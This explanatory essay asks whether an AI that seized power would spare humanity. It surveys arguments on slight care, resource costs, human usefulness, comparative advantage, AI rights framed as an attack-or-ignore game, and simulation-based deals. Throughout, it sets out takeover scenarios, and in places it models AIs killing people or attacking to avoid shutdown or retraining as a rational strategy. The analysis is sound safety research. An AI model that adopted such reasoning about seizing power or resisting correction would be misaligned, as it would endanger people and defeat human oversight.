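A weak AI might kill people to gain power. It could threaten mass death to make governments surrender, and carry out the threat if they refused. Suppose killing a billion people would raise its chance of success from 95 to 96 per cent. Slight concern for people, enough to give up a billionth of its resources to spare them, would hardly deter it, because the extra percentage point would be worth ten million times as much to it. Redwood Research expects more deaths from weaker AIs for this reason, and points out that failed takeover attempts could also kill many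 people. But a weak AI might need human allies for a while, which would give it a reason to kill fewer people.

An impatient AI would also lose a lot by sparing people if doing so delayed it. If it valued everything 10 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would take away nearly 0.9 per cent of the value of everything it hoped for. That is roughly 500 million times the loss implied by Ord's figures. But such an AI would have less to gain from a takeover that took years, and Redwood Research thinks it would be more willing to accept a deal from people instead.

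People could even die through neglect. Redwood Research observes that human organisations are bad at acting on very minor priorities unrelated to their other work, even when doing so would take few resources. A company may sincerely prefer not to kill the newts in a pond on its building site, but kill them anyway because nobody has the job of moving them. An AI that slightly preferred people to live might likewise never act on that preference. Redwood Research thinks this is unlikely, since an AI that could run a huge industrial expansion would probably be better at handling details than humans are.

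Because sparing humans would take so few of an AI's resources, a small dislike would also be enough for it to kill us. Christiano says that when so little is at stake for the AI, even tiny preferences for or against sparing us will outweigh the resources. For example, an AI might dislike humans a little, or it might want this particular planet for a data centre.

### Why a low price is not a motive

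People who want AI to develop faster often say that the solar system is big enough for everyone. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies by working out what our share of the sunlight would cost. Earth, with radius r, catches the light that falls on a disc of area πr². At Earth's distance d, all the Sun's light is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The share is therefore

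πr²/4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)²/(4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury goods magnate, is about $77. Yudkowsky observes that Arnault's wealth doesn't mean he will give you $77.

The example irritated several readers. One pointed out that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another said that Arnault refuses such requests because so many people could make them. Giving $77 to each of eight billion people would cost him over $600 billion, whereas an AI would have only one Earth to spare. A third thought it mattered that we are asking to keep something we already have, rather than asking for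 a present.

These are good objections to the example, but they don't show that a big solar system would protect us. Arnault gives to charity because he wants to, and he might let a stranger keep $77 because he has some respect for strangers or their property. Yudkowsky had already said that Arnault could spend $77 on anything "if he wanted to", and that the argument depends almost entirely on that condition. The readers have given reasons why Arnault would want to, but they haven't shown that an AI would.

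Another hope is that an AI would be easygoing and stop after taking a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He adds that a lazy AI might build an energetic one to do its work. This is a reason to expect that at least one AI will want all the sunlight, if developers keep building more ambitious systems and nobody stops them.

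### How much care would be enough?

If the AI does care slightly about people, it will still have to weigh them against everything else it wants. Suppose it has R = 10¹² units of resources and spends x on its other aims and y on people, so x + y = R. The weight w measures how much it cares about people compared with its other aims.

Suppose first that extra resources matter less to the AI the more it has already spent on something, as a second coat matters less to someone who has one. We can write the total value as

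log(1 + x) + w log(1 + y)

If everything goes to the other aims, the last unit adds only about 1/(1 + R), or 10⁻¹². The first unit spent on people would add about w. The AI will therefore spend something on people whenever w is greater than about 10⁻¹². The best amount is

y = (w(1 + R) − 1)/(1 + w)

Now suppose that every unit is worth the same however many the AI has already spent. The total value is

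x + wy

Moving a unit from the other aims to people loses 1 and gains w. People get nothing unless w is at least 1.

| Weight on people, w | Units for people if extra units matter less and less | Units for people if every unit matters equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹³ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 × 10⁻¹² | About 1 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁹ | About 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | About 333 billion | 0 |
| 2 | About 667 billion | 1,000 billion |

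Each unit is a trillionth of the total. Redwood Research roughly estimates that one unit might be enough for digital copies of people, and that 1,000 should be enough to keep Earth habitable. In the middle column, an AI that cares a billion times more about its other aims than about people still keeps Earth habitable. In the last column, an AI gives people nothing even if it cares half as much about them as about everything else.

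An AI could value human lives and still be willing to delay its expansion only briefly to spare them. A reader replying to Redwood Research imagined an AI that counts killing a living person as a loss of 1 and using a star for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000. The reader thought this AI would slow its industry down to avoid killing anyone, because 8 billion deaths would matter more to it than the solar system. But Ord estimates that each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach, which is about 9,500 stars a second if a galaxy has 100 billion stars. This AI would value everyone alive as much as 8 million stars, so it would wait about fourteen minutes to avoid killing them.

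The example shows how many stars Christiano's small fractions can represent. A month's delay would lose only one part in 60 billion, but by Ord's count that is about 25 billion stars, or roughly three for every person alive. An AI that cared about the percentage would hardly notice the loss, while one that valued each star equally would wait a month only if it thought a human life was worth more than three stars. Such an AI might still shelter people or copy their brains if this didn't delay its expansion much.

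People's charity looks more like the shape in the middle column, since they support many causes at once instead of giving everything to the best one. An AI with many separate drives might also divide its resources among them, and then even a very weak drive could get a small share. Yudkowsky expects at least one of an AI's drives to have no natural limit, so the AI would always gain something by using a little more energy. But an AI could have an unlimited drive for one thing and still set aside a billionth of its resources for another.

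### Would training produce slight care?

Christiano thinks there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. Training shapes preferences in a messy way, and he suspects that most minds don't end up with very simple or consistent preferences. He also knows of no intelligent system that we could be confident wouldn't care at all. Redwood Research likewise thinks it more likely than not that an AI would care slightly.

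Soares replies that making an AI care about people a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a podcast interview, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would only have to care about us very slightly to spare us. But he says that making it care slightly is no easier than making it care completely, just as somebody has to write all of Windows 11 even if a computer will run it only a tiny part of the time.

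The comparison is right that even a faint wish for people to be well takes a lot of understanding, because the wish has to be about actual people and what is good for them. It is less convincing about how much the AI has to care. A programmer has to write Windows on purpose, but training can leave a model with preferences that nobody intended, as it did with the key collector, so slight concern for people could also arise by accident. Developers who failed to make an AI's concern for people strong enough to prevent a takeover might still have made it strong enough to prevent extinction.

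*Niceness is unnatural* gives a reason to doubt that an AI would become kind by accident. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, and compassion was one of the results. Its exact form depended on many details of human life. A very different mind, shaped by other details, would probably end up with something we wouldn't recognise as niceness. Power might also corrupt it in an unfamiliar way, so nobody would know what to guard against.

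This makes an exact copy of human kindness unlikely. It is weaker evidence that an AI would have no kindness at all. If many features of human life each made us a little kinder, there may be many ways to become a little kind. AI training has some of its own, since models learn from human writing and developers reward them for treating people well.

A reader asked Soares why today's language models, which seem to care about people more than a little, didn't count against his view. He answered that a model's ability to predict what a caring person would say is poor evidence that it cares. If it does care, he expects it to care about things that usually accompany human wellbeing but could stop doing so once the AI had the power to change the world. The reader replied that a model with a good grasp of human concepts should be easier to train towards the right ones. The experiments in the last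 section give both of them some support, since a model's good behaviour can carry over to unfamiliar tests but a small amount of bad training can undo it.

Redwood Research suggests that an AI that thought carefully about its values would probably settle on something less specific than a preference about the particular people alive today. This is a reason to doubt that an AI would want to kill people for its own satisfaction. But the same reasoning makes it less likely that an AI would care even slightly about the people alive today, since reflection that removed a grudge against them might also remove any fondness for them.

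### Could an AI make something better than people?

Even an AI that valued something about people might not keep them, because it could probably use the same resources to make something that supplied more of what it valued. Soares illustrates this replacement argument with horses, whose numbers fell sharply after cars became common. The horses that remain are mostly there because people like them. If an AI liked having people around, he thinks they would be safe only if it preferred them to all the "puppets" it could build by taking them apart.

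Suppose training has left an AI wanting approval. People would supply some, but not constantly, because they sleep, complain and change their minds. The reader who replied to Redwood Research expects an AI like this to fill its computers with crude simulated humans who praise its work day and night. One of Yudkowsky's readers gives a similar example. An AI might prefer a world with more happy humans, other things being equal, but really want one particular process in the human brain. It would then cover the Earth with chips that carry out only that process.

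Soares thinks people do something similar when they protect nature. If we had complete power over the wilderness, we might stop animals suffering in it, adjust the rest to our taste, and end up with something that only looked like the original. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* humans, but he doesn't count the AI's improved version of us as our survival.

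The argument is convincing if an AI values people for some quality they have, but much less so if it values the people themselves. A man who loves his brother doesn't want to replace him with somebody who has the same sense of humour and better health. One of Soares's readers suggests that an AI might learn from human culture to respect the boundaries of any creature whose interests count morally. That respect wouldn't lead the AI to create people if there were none, but it would lead it to leave existing people alone. The AI would have no reason to replace them, because it wouldn't be trying to produce as much of anything as possible.

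An AI might decide on reflection that it is arbitrary to favour existing people over better ones it could make. Some philosophers agree, though most people who hear their arguments stay attached to their families. If extra resources matter less to the AI the more it has, it also has little reason to replace anyone. The atoms in eight billion bodies would add almost nothing to a universe already full of beings it had made, so even a slight attachment to existing people could save them.

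This disagreement affects what people mean when they say that AI will kill us. Soares says he hasn't thought much about exactly what would happen to us, because he is mainly concerned with making the future of the universe wonderful. He thinks that in nearly every case where something of us might survive a takeover, we would first go through something he would call death. Shulman objects that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He says that people who warn about AI shouldn't predict near-certain death if the evidence doesn't support it, just as climate activists shouldn't claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denies misleading anyone. He and Christiano agree that a takeover would be a disaster even if everyone survived it.

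### Hinton's proposal for maternal care

Geoffrey Hinton would rather not depend on AI caring about people only slightly. In 2025 he proposed that developers try to build something like maternal instincts into AI systems. He reasoned that a mother and her baby are our only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The baby has that control because its mother can't bear to hear it cry.

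Care of this kind would avoid several of the problems with slight care. A mother doesn't give up her child to save a month or a small fraction of her income, and she would usually protect it in a war. She also wouldn't exchange it for a baby that cried less. If an AI cared about each of us that way, the replacement argument would fail, and so would most of the arguments about resources.

Yudkowsky complains that when he refutes the claim that the solar system is big enough to share, people answer that superintelligences will love us like parents, which he wants them to defend as a separate claim. Hinton is telling developers to aim for that kind of love, not predicting that it will arise by itself, so the complaint doesn't apply to him. But his proposal does face the objection in *Niceness is unnatural*. Maternal care in humans depends on hormones, pregnancy, and a long evolutionary history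 in which mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI a lasting equivalent. Developers would also find it hard to tell whether they had succeeded, because a model trained on a great deal of text about mothers can easily write like one.

The comparison is also weak because mothers expect their babies to grow up and make their own decisions, and people wouldn't grow up to equal a superintelligence. Mothers respond to their babies' needs but don't take orders from them. If the AI went on treating us as infants, it would keep us fed and safe but ignore our objections for our own good, leaving us permanently disempowered even if it loved us.

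## Would people be useful enough to keep?

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them if they were worth more to it alive than dead. At first they almost certainly would be, because people run the machines that run the AI.

### Who would keep the power on?

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. A reply published by AI Impacts points out that the AI would probably stop working too. Power stations need staff, and people have to make and fit new parts for the grid as old ones break. The chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years. Replacing them depends on one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few companies at each stage, in different parts of the world. Much of the know-how is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job,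 and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

The chips wouldn't all fail together. Suppose the average chip lasts six years and an old one is no more likely to fail than a new one. The share still working after t years is then e^(−t/6), which falls to a tenth after about 14 years. An AI that could manage with a tenth of the world's chips would have more than a decade to learn to make its own, provided it also had electricity. Living off old chips may be one of the obvious partial solutions that one reader complained the AI Impacts post overlooks because it doesn't consider the problem from the viewpoint of an AI that wants to solve it.

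AI Impacts makes the better point that an AI would need practice before it could safely do without people. It might work out in theory how to run the whole supply chain, but if it killed everyone before trying, it would be gambling its future on untested skills. Robots with good hands wouldn't remove that risk, since most people have good hands and still have to learn a trade. The AI could practise first, but people would more easily notice it making semiconductors than lying about its goals.

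That helps only if people would object to what they noticed. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026), the biophysicist Stock argues that a superintelligence has no need to enslave people, who already build its data centres and mine its rare earths without being forced. He doesn't believe the doomsday scenarios, but he imagines how an AI that wanted to be rid of us might do it. It would wait about a hundred years while people and AI together built robots to run the factories and do everything else that people do. The AI wouldn't have to hide this, because people would be buying and selling the robots.

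The hundred-year figure is a guess, but the AI stops depending on people when machines can mine, manufacture and repair everything needed to make more machines. Until then, it has a reason to keep a large economy going, because the chip engineers it needs also need farmers and doctors. It has much less reason to spare people whom that economy could do without.

The argument also assumes that the AI wants to survive. An AI with only short-term goals might not, but it would also have less reason to take over. AI Impacts acknowledges, though, that people sometimes commit murder and then suicide.

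### Trading with a stronger partner

Even once machines can do every job better than people, people might still have something to sell. The economist David Ricardo explained why two centuries ago with the principle of comparative advantage. In his essay about Arnault's $77, Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50.

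Now suppose Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Freedonia spends 8 hours on the buns and saves the 9 hours it would have spent making hotdogs. Sylvania spends 15 hours on the hotdogs and saves the 20 hours it would have spent making buns. Both countries finish sooner, even though Freedonia is faster at making each food, because Sylvania gives up only 1.5 buns for each hotdog it makes, while Freedonia gives up 2.25.

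Freedonia can only trade with Sylvania or leave it alone. Some people hope that an AI would treat us the same way, but a powerful AI could also seize our land. Imagine a woman who makes 8 loaves a day and eats 3. By trading with her, an AI could get at most the other 5. If it seized the land that feeds her, it could use that land to power a machine that makes 100 loaves a day.

In general, if s is what she can spare, m is what a machine could make with her land, and c is what it costs to remove her, the AI does better by trading only when

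s > m − c

With these figures, the AI would be better off keeping her only if removing her used up more than 95 loaves a day. Better tools might not save her, because even if the AI made her ten times as productive, she would have 77 loaves to spare, which is still fewer than 100. This is consistent with Ricardo's result that two sides can both be better off trading than having nothing to do with each other, but one of them might gain even more by robbery.

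*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that comparative advantage guarantees people a benefit only if they can refuse to trade. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal trade cloth and wine, and either country could refuse and make both for itself. The post imagines a different model, in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal and tells everyone there what to produce. He would still do well to give each country the work it is relatively best at, but whether the Portuguese benefit would depend entirely on what he wants, because their alternative is now death instead of self-sufficiency. So even if the woman could make more loaves than the machine, the AI might prefer to force her to work rather than pay her.

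An AI that never took anything by force might still leave a worker to starve. The economics website Econlib notes that the theory of comparative advantage doesn't predict how the two sides of a trade divide the gains. Suppose a machine can do her day's work for the price of one loaf of bread. Nobody will pay her more than a loaf a day, and she needs three to live. If she rents her land, the AI can also offer her landlord far more than she can.

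### Horses and ants

After cars arrived, horses could pull carts as well as before, but owners had less and less reason to buy them hay. According to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the horse population fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910. An 80 per cent fall among today's 8.1 billion people would leave about 1.6 billion. Horses still had some work on farms and in sport, and the page suggests that their population would have fallen further if somebody had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper to own and more fun to ride.

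Working alongside AI instead of competing with it may not keep people useful. Another page on the site, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, says that a person helped by a chess program plays better than a person alone but worse than the program alone. Doctors who combine their own judgement with an AI's diagnosis often do worse than the AI alone. If an AI wanted a variety of opinions, it could design minds that differed from one another more than people do. Chess and diagnosis are tasks with right answers, so they are weaker evidence about work that customers value because a person does it. But an AI in power would be the customer, and it would need some reason to value having a person do the work.

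People who think an AI wouldn't bother to trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks this comparison underrates how useful ants could be. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, so she guesses that $5 would be enough to attract them away from foraging. In return they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. She estimates that the cafeteria's crumbs weigh less than 50 grams, and a colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot carcass in about three weeks, or roughly 70 grams a day. Ants would be even better value inside pipes or on the outside of skyscrapers.

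Grace argues that we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we'll give them something in return, and they may be unable to remember a promise for five minutes. If we could tell them, we might start by offering a plate of honey in the garden to any colony that left the house. An AI can talk to us, so it could make us that sort of offer. Taking people's land by force wouldn't get it their labour, just as killing ants doesn't get them to clean our pipes.

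This is a good answer to the claim that a big enough difference in power makes trade pointless, but it is less reassuring about how long trade would last. Ants would be worth hiring because they can do things we can't, and Grace accepts that this will arguably stop being true of us and AI at some point. She wonders whether an AI might want to trade with ants for longer than with people, since it could probably work out how to talk to them. People could still offer to get out of the way, but the AI would give them at most what it saved by not having to remove them, and a stronger AI would save less.

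### Would legal rights for AI make peace pay?

Unlike horses, people own the farms and the car factories. They could live on rent and dividends after their labour lost its value, provided that AI respected their property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people should make AI safer by giving it some property rights of its own.

They treat people and AI as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. An attack means trying to put the other side permanently out of action. For people, that could mean switching the AI off or retraining it, which its owner is legally free to do and often has reason to do. An AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the company than a replacement with an overlap of 80 per cent. Salib and Goldstein give the results these values, with the AI's first:

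| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If people ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do people, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on the order of the numbers. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that on other assumptions the conflict might be a different and easier game.

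Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be deleted might help, but not reliably. People could still make the AI work for them, though they would have to treat it better. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that submits would then get 1,500 instead of nothing, and people would get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI would obey, because fighting would get it only 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it fighting, and keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. They couldn't do both, because that would take more than 4,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt people's promise not to delete it, since they would gain by breaking that promise.

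Contracts are more promising because they create value instead of transferring it between the sides. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time for its own use, and a court could make either side pay if it broke the agreement. A contract not to attack each other would be worthless, since a successful attack might leave no courts to sue in. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on a very large number of ordinary deals, which would make the long-run gains from trade worth more than anything either side could seize now.

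In the table, each side gets 3,000 from peace and 5,000 from a surprise attack, so trade would have to be worth more than 2,000 to each side to make peace the best response to a peaceful opponent. Attacking would still be the best response to an opponent who is about to attack, because 1,000 is better than nothing. Trade on this scale would make peace possible, but each side would also have to trust the other not to attack first.

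Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI of moderate power, which has some chance of winning a fight and some reason to fear losing it. They say that a much stronger AI might need nothing from people and run no risk by attacking. If it could take everything undamaged, an attack would be worth the full 6,000 to it whatever people did, and trade would have to add more than 3,000 to be the better choice. As with the woman's land, but on a larger scale, the AI would be comparing what people could sell it with what it could make from everything they own. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep people valuable long after AI overtakes them. Comparative advantage may well give an AI reasons to buy from people, but taking could still be better for it than buying.

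Rights could also end an AI's dependence on people sooner, since an AI that can own property can buy enough power stations and robot factories to manage without human help. The proposal makes most sense while neither side can be sure of winning, and its value would depend on how people used the time it gave them.

### A reward from outside

An AI that has nothing to fear from people might still spare them in case something stronger is watching. This idea goes back at least to 2007, when Rolf Nelson suggested it on an internet message board, and Bostrom later discussed a version of it. David Matolcsi gives a detailed version in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024).

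Matolcsi supposes that some civilisations like ours will build a superintelligence that shares their values, and will go on to control a large part of the universe. He proposes that they use a little of their wealth to simulate worlds where somebody is about to build a dangerous AI. The simulations would be so good that an AI which had just taken over couldn't tell that it was in one. If it spared the people there and changed its own code so that it would never harm them, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harmed the people, or tried to find out whether it was in a simulation before making that commitment, it could expect at most a computer to run on.

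Now suppose that an AI takes over our world. It can't rule out that it is in one of these tests. If its world is real, sparing people means giving up one planet, and if it is in a test, sparing them earns it ten. Let p be the probability that it is in a test. An AI that simply wants as many real planets as possible should spare people when

10p > 1 − p

which is true if p is more than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. People today don't need to be able to build such simulations. The AI only has to believe that somebody like us eventually will.

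Matolcsi says this is basically what other writers call acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can never communicate, in which each does its share because it predicts that the other will. The other party might be a distant civilisation, or humans in another branch of reality where things went better. Soares had already criticised hopes like these in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, where he calls it a common confusion to think that agents who reason this way would be friendly to one another. He discussed a proposal much like Matolcsi's in the comments on that post. Matolcsi quotes those replies and says Soares grudgingly agreed that it might work.

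Soares accepts that some copies of an AI may be in simulations, but he sees no particular reason to expect the simulators to reward it for being nice to people, since they might want something else. Matolcsi answers that the beings most likely to simulate Earth at this moment in its history are Earth's own descendants, and that friendly descendants have at least as much reason to do it as hostile ones. This is plausible but hard to check. If the AI thought of many other possible simulators, it might stop trying to guess what they would reward and do what it wanted.

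Soares also doubts that the successful civilisations could afford the reward. Running more simulations makes an AI more likely to be in one, but it also means more rewards to pay. For an AI that adds up its resources across all the worlds where it might be, sparing people is worthwhile if

sπ > (1 − s)k

Here s is the share of civilisations like ours that succeed, π is the fraction of their resources that they devote to rewards, and k is the fraction of its own resources that the AI gives up by sparing people. The AI may lose resources mainly through delay, as in Christiano's estimates. Matolcsi allows that a year's delay could lose it up to a hundred-millionth of everything it might reach, if aliens were competing for the same space. He thinks the successful civilisations could easily give about one part in ten million of their resources. With those figures, s again has to be more than 1/11.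 If the civilisations were willing to give a thousandth, a success rate of about one in 100,000 would be enough.

Soares suspects that success may be far rarer than that. He thinks the outcome may already be almost settled, so that we would fail in nearly every version of the future that starts from today. He supposes that we are 75 lucky quantum events away from success, each with even odds. The success rate is then

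2⁻⁷⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻²³

If the reachable universe has 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, an offer of all of it from the winners would be worth about a twentieth of a star to the AI. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are anywhere near that bad. He also thinks Soares starts counting too late. The civilisations making the offer don't have to share our present situation, so Matolcsi would count how often civilisations roughly like ours succeed, starting perhaps two hundred years ago. That seems a fair reply, because a society that prepared better than we did could still make the same promise.

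Soares also objects that the winners wouldn't know what to offer, since one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. This matters less in Matolcsi's version, because the simulators can study each AI to see what it wants, and planets are useful for making almost anything. Finally, Soares guesses that the winners would rather spend their resources on themselves. Anyone who only wants to maximize total happiness would refuse to give up ten planets to save one. Matolcsi replies that many people would give up resources to stop their friends and children being killed, that he intends to do so himself, and that a few such people would be enough.

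Matolcsi gives several other ways his plan could fail. The AI might refuse to give up a planet for the sake of simulators it can't see. Its goals might be so cruel that no decent civilisation could reward it. It would also have to bind itself and all its successors before it became clever enough to check whether it was in a simulation. He admits this would basically require the AI to solve the alignment problem for itself.

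If everything worked, people would keep the Earth for at least a billion years, while the AI took the rest of the universe and prevented them from building a rival, though many people might die during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward according to how many people it killed, but losing a few planets would hardly deter an AI that was racing against rivals, and neither would caring slightly about people. He doesn't expect the AI to drop a nuclear bomb on Papua New Guinea for no reason, but he thinks his argument wouldn't stop it from destroying the United States if that would help it win.

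## Would an AI keep people because they are interesting or amusing?

Most pets do no useful work, and their owners generally keep them for company. People with nothing left to sell to an AI might survive in the same way, if the AI liked having them around. Computer scientists have been comparing our future with that of pets for more than fifty years.

### From Minsky's pets to Gates's cats and dogs

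The best-known version of this idea comes from a Life magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach asked computer scientists where such machines might lead. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, worried about computers taking control. He said people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers put up with them, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

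Minsky may not have used exactly these words, since he later said the magazine had misquoted his prediction, in the same article, of a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* attributes a gloomier prediction to him, from about 1967, that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets".

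Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, told Omni magazine he pictured a time "when we will be to robots what dogs are to humans". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* takes this to mean companionship and mutual love, though the remark would fit a guard dog or a stray equally well. Bill Gates made a similar comparison in a New York Times interview in the autumn of 2026. According to NTV's *Bill Gates'ten yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), a Turkish report of the interview, he was discussing the risk of losing control when he said we would be to AI what cats and dogs are to us.

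These remarks are about how far ahead of us the machines would be, and they don't explain why a machine would want a pet. Minsky attributed it to luck. Our own habits aren't very encouraging, since we are much cleverer than thousands of other mammal species, such as bats and pangolins, but keep only a few as pets. We have also spent thousands of years breeding dogs to suit us, so people kept as pets by an AI might not stay much like us. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that even a well-treated pet isn't free.

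### Four reasons to keep somebody

An AI might keep people to study them, for entertainment, for companionship, or to preserve them, just as a laboratory, a circus, a family and a museum might each keep a monkey for a different reason.

| Motive | What the AI would want | What else could supply it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific interest | To find something out | Dissection, records, simulations | Learning the answer |
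| Amusement | Something enjoyable to watch or play with | A better toy | Boredom |
| Affection | The good of these particular people | Nothing | A change in the AI's values |
| Preserving history | To keep part of the past | Archives, preserved bodies | Deciding that the archive is enough |

Affection protects people best, because an AI that felt it would not accept a substitute for them. Hinton's proposal for maternal care relies on this motive, and slight care would be a weak form of it. An AI could have any of the other three motives without caring how anyone's life goes.

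Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that an AI would both care about preserving its history and want living people for that purpose (*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on their book's website). Even if it did value the past, it could preserve our brains in something like amber, or keep a record of how our atoms were arranged.

The most plausible story they know of in which humanity lives on after an AI takeover involves that file. The AI's probes meet a distant alien civilisation, and the aliens buy a copy of the file and run digital people from it in a kind of zoo, for their own purposes. It would then be debatable whether everyone had really died.

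### Games a superintelligence might play with us

An AI that kept people for amusement could treat them in many different ways. In *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues (2016) sorted the games that people play with children, beginners and animals into four kinds, and imagined a superintelligence in the stronger position.

| Kind of game | What people do now | What a superintelligence might do |
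|---|---|---|
| Friendly | A parent pretends to be a scary monster | Send a city-devouring monster for people to defeat together |
| Learning | An owner teaches a dog to shake hands | Show other AIs what its human can do |
| Observation | A family watches fish in a tank | Build a historical setting and watch people explore it |
| Domination | A hunter shoots a deer for sport | Hunt people, or breed them for competitions |

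A superintelligence might play games because its designers gave it a taste for them, or because it developed from a program that played them. If developers made it by copying a human brain, it could inherit our playfulness. It might also play to learn, since a game lets a learner practise without much risk. Isaksen and colleagues think it might choose to play with us because we would be the most advanced general intelligence around apart from the AIs. It might also find us hard to predict in detail, just as we find much simpler animals hard to predict.

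Unlike usefulness, amusement could be a reason to keep people even if we weren't good at anything. Isaksen and colleagues suggest that when two superintelligences of unequal power played each other, the stronger could take some humans onto its team as a handicap. They also imagine a game of alliances and negotiation for 100 people, each advised by an AI. The AIs could play it better alone, but the people would add drama and uncertainty, so mistakes that would make them less useful as workers may improve the game.

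The friendly games are less reassuring than they look. An adult playing noughts and crosses with a four-year-old knows how to force a draw, and may lose on purpose to keep the child interested. The adult plays mostly out of affection, because the child enjoys the game. An AI that wanted only its own amusement would have no reason to lose on purpose, or to stop playing when we stopped enjoying it.

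Isaksen and colleagues describe an AI originally programmed to win as many games as possible. It might force every living person to play against it constantly, because that would be the quickest way to add to its score, and it might not even notice that people weren't enjoying themselves. The researchers compare this to an online player who kills beginners to collect their gold, without caring whether it spoils the game for them. They think cruelty for its own sake is more likely in an AI copied from a human brain, if people have an inborn wish to dominate weaker creatures.

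This is all reasoning by analogy, and they don't claim to know what a superintelligence would want. Playing to learn is the best-supported reason they give, because it requires no human instinct. But they also cite the game designer Raph Koster, who thinks a game is fun only while the player is learning from it. If he is right, the AI's amusement would depend on its curiosity, and it would tire of us once it had nothing left to learn from us.

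### Musk's curious AI

In a talk introducing the aims of his company xAI, Elon Musk said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than no humanity (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). In his view, all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system put together are probably less interesting than humanity.

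To show that people would be safe, the argument needs something like the following steps:

1. The AI's main aim is to understand the universe.
2. People are more interesting than anything else the AI could make from the same matter.
3. An AI preserves whatever interests it.
4. Its interest in people lasts.
5. Therefore the AI will keep people.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He is fond of curiosity and shares Musk's unease about programming one group's morality into an AI. But he thinks developers couldn't build a maximally curious AI, and that it would be dangerous if they could.

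Training an AI to be curious would run into the same problem as the key collector. Developers would have to reward actions that looked curious and punish ones that didn't, and many different aims would earn the same rewards. Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test by uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to Neptune's moons. Its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might empty the solar system so that there was nothing left for it to be wrong about. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and ban people from having children because children would make the world more complicated.

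Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would feel fascination. Chess programs win without anything like a human player's dedication, and *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that an AI could likewise investigate the world without anything like human curiosity. This is a good reason not to expect fascination to arise by itself, but it is less of an objection to Musk's approach, since he intends to build it in.

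Musk also avoided the alternative of training an AI to be good because he feared that such an AI could easily flip into its opposite. This is called the Waluigi effect, after a villain in the Super Mario games. In 2023 Alexander saw little evidence of it. In a later experiment, training GPT-4o on examples of insecure code made it act like a villain, so the fear is more reasonable now than it was then. But Alexander also pointed out that curiosity wouldn't avoid the problem, because a curious AI could flip into one that preferred boring moon dust to cities.

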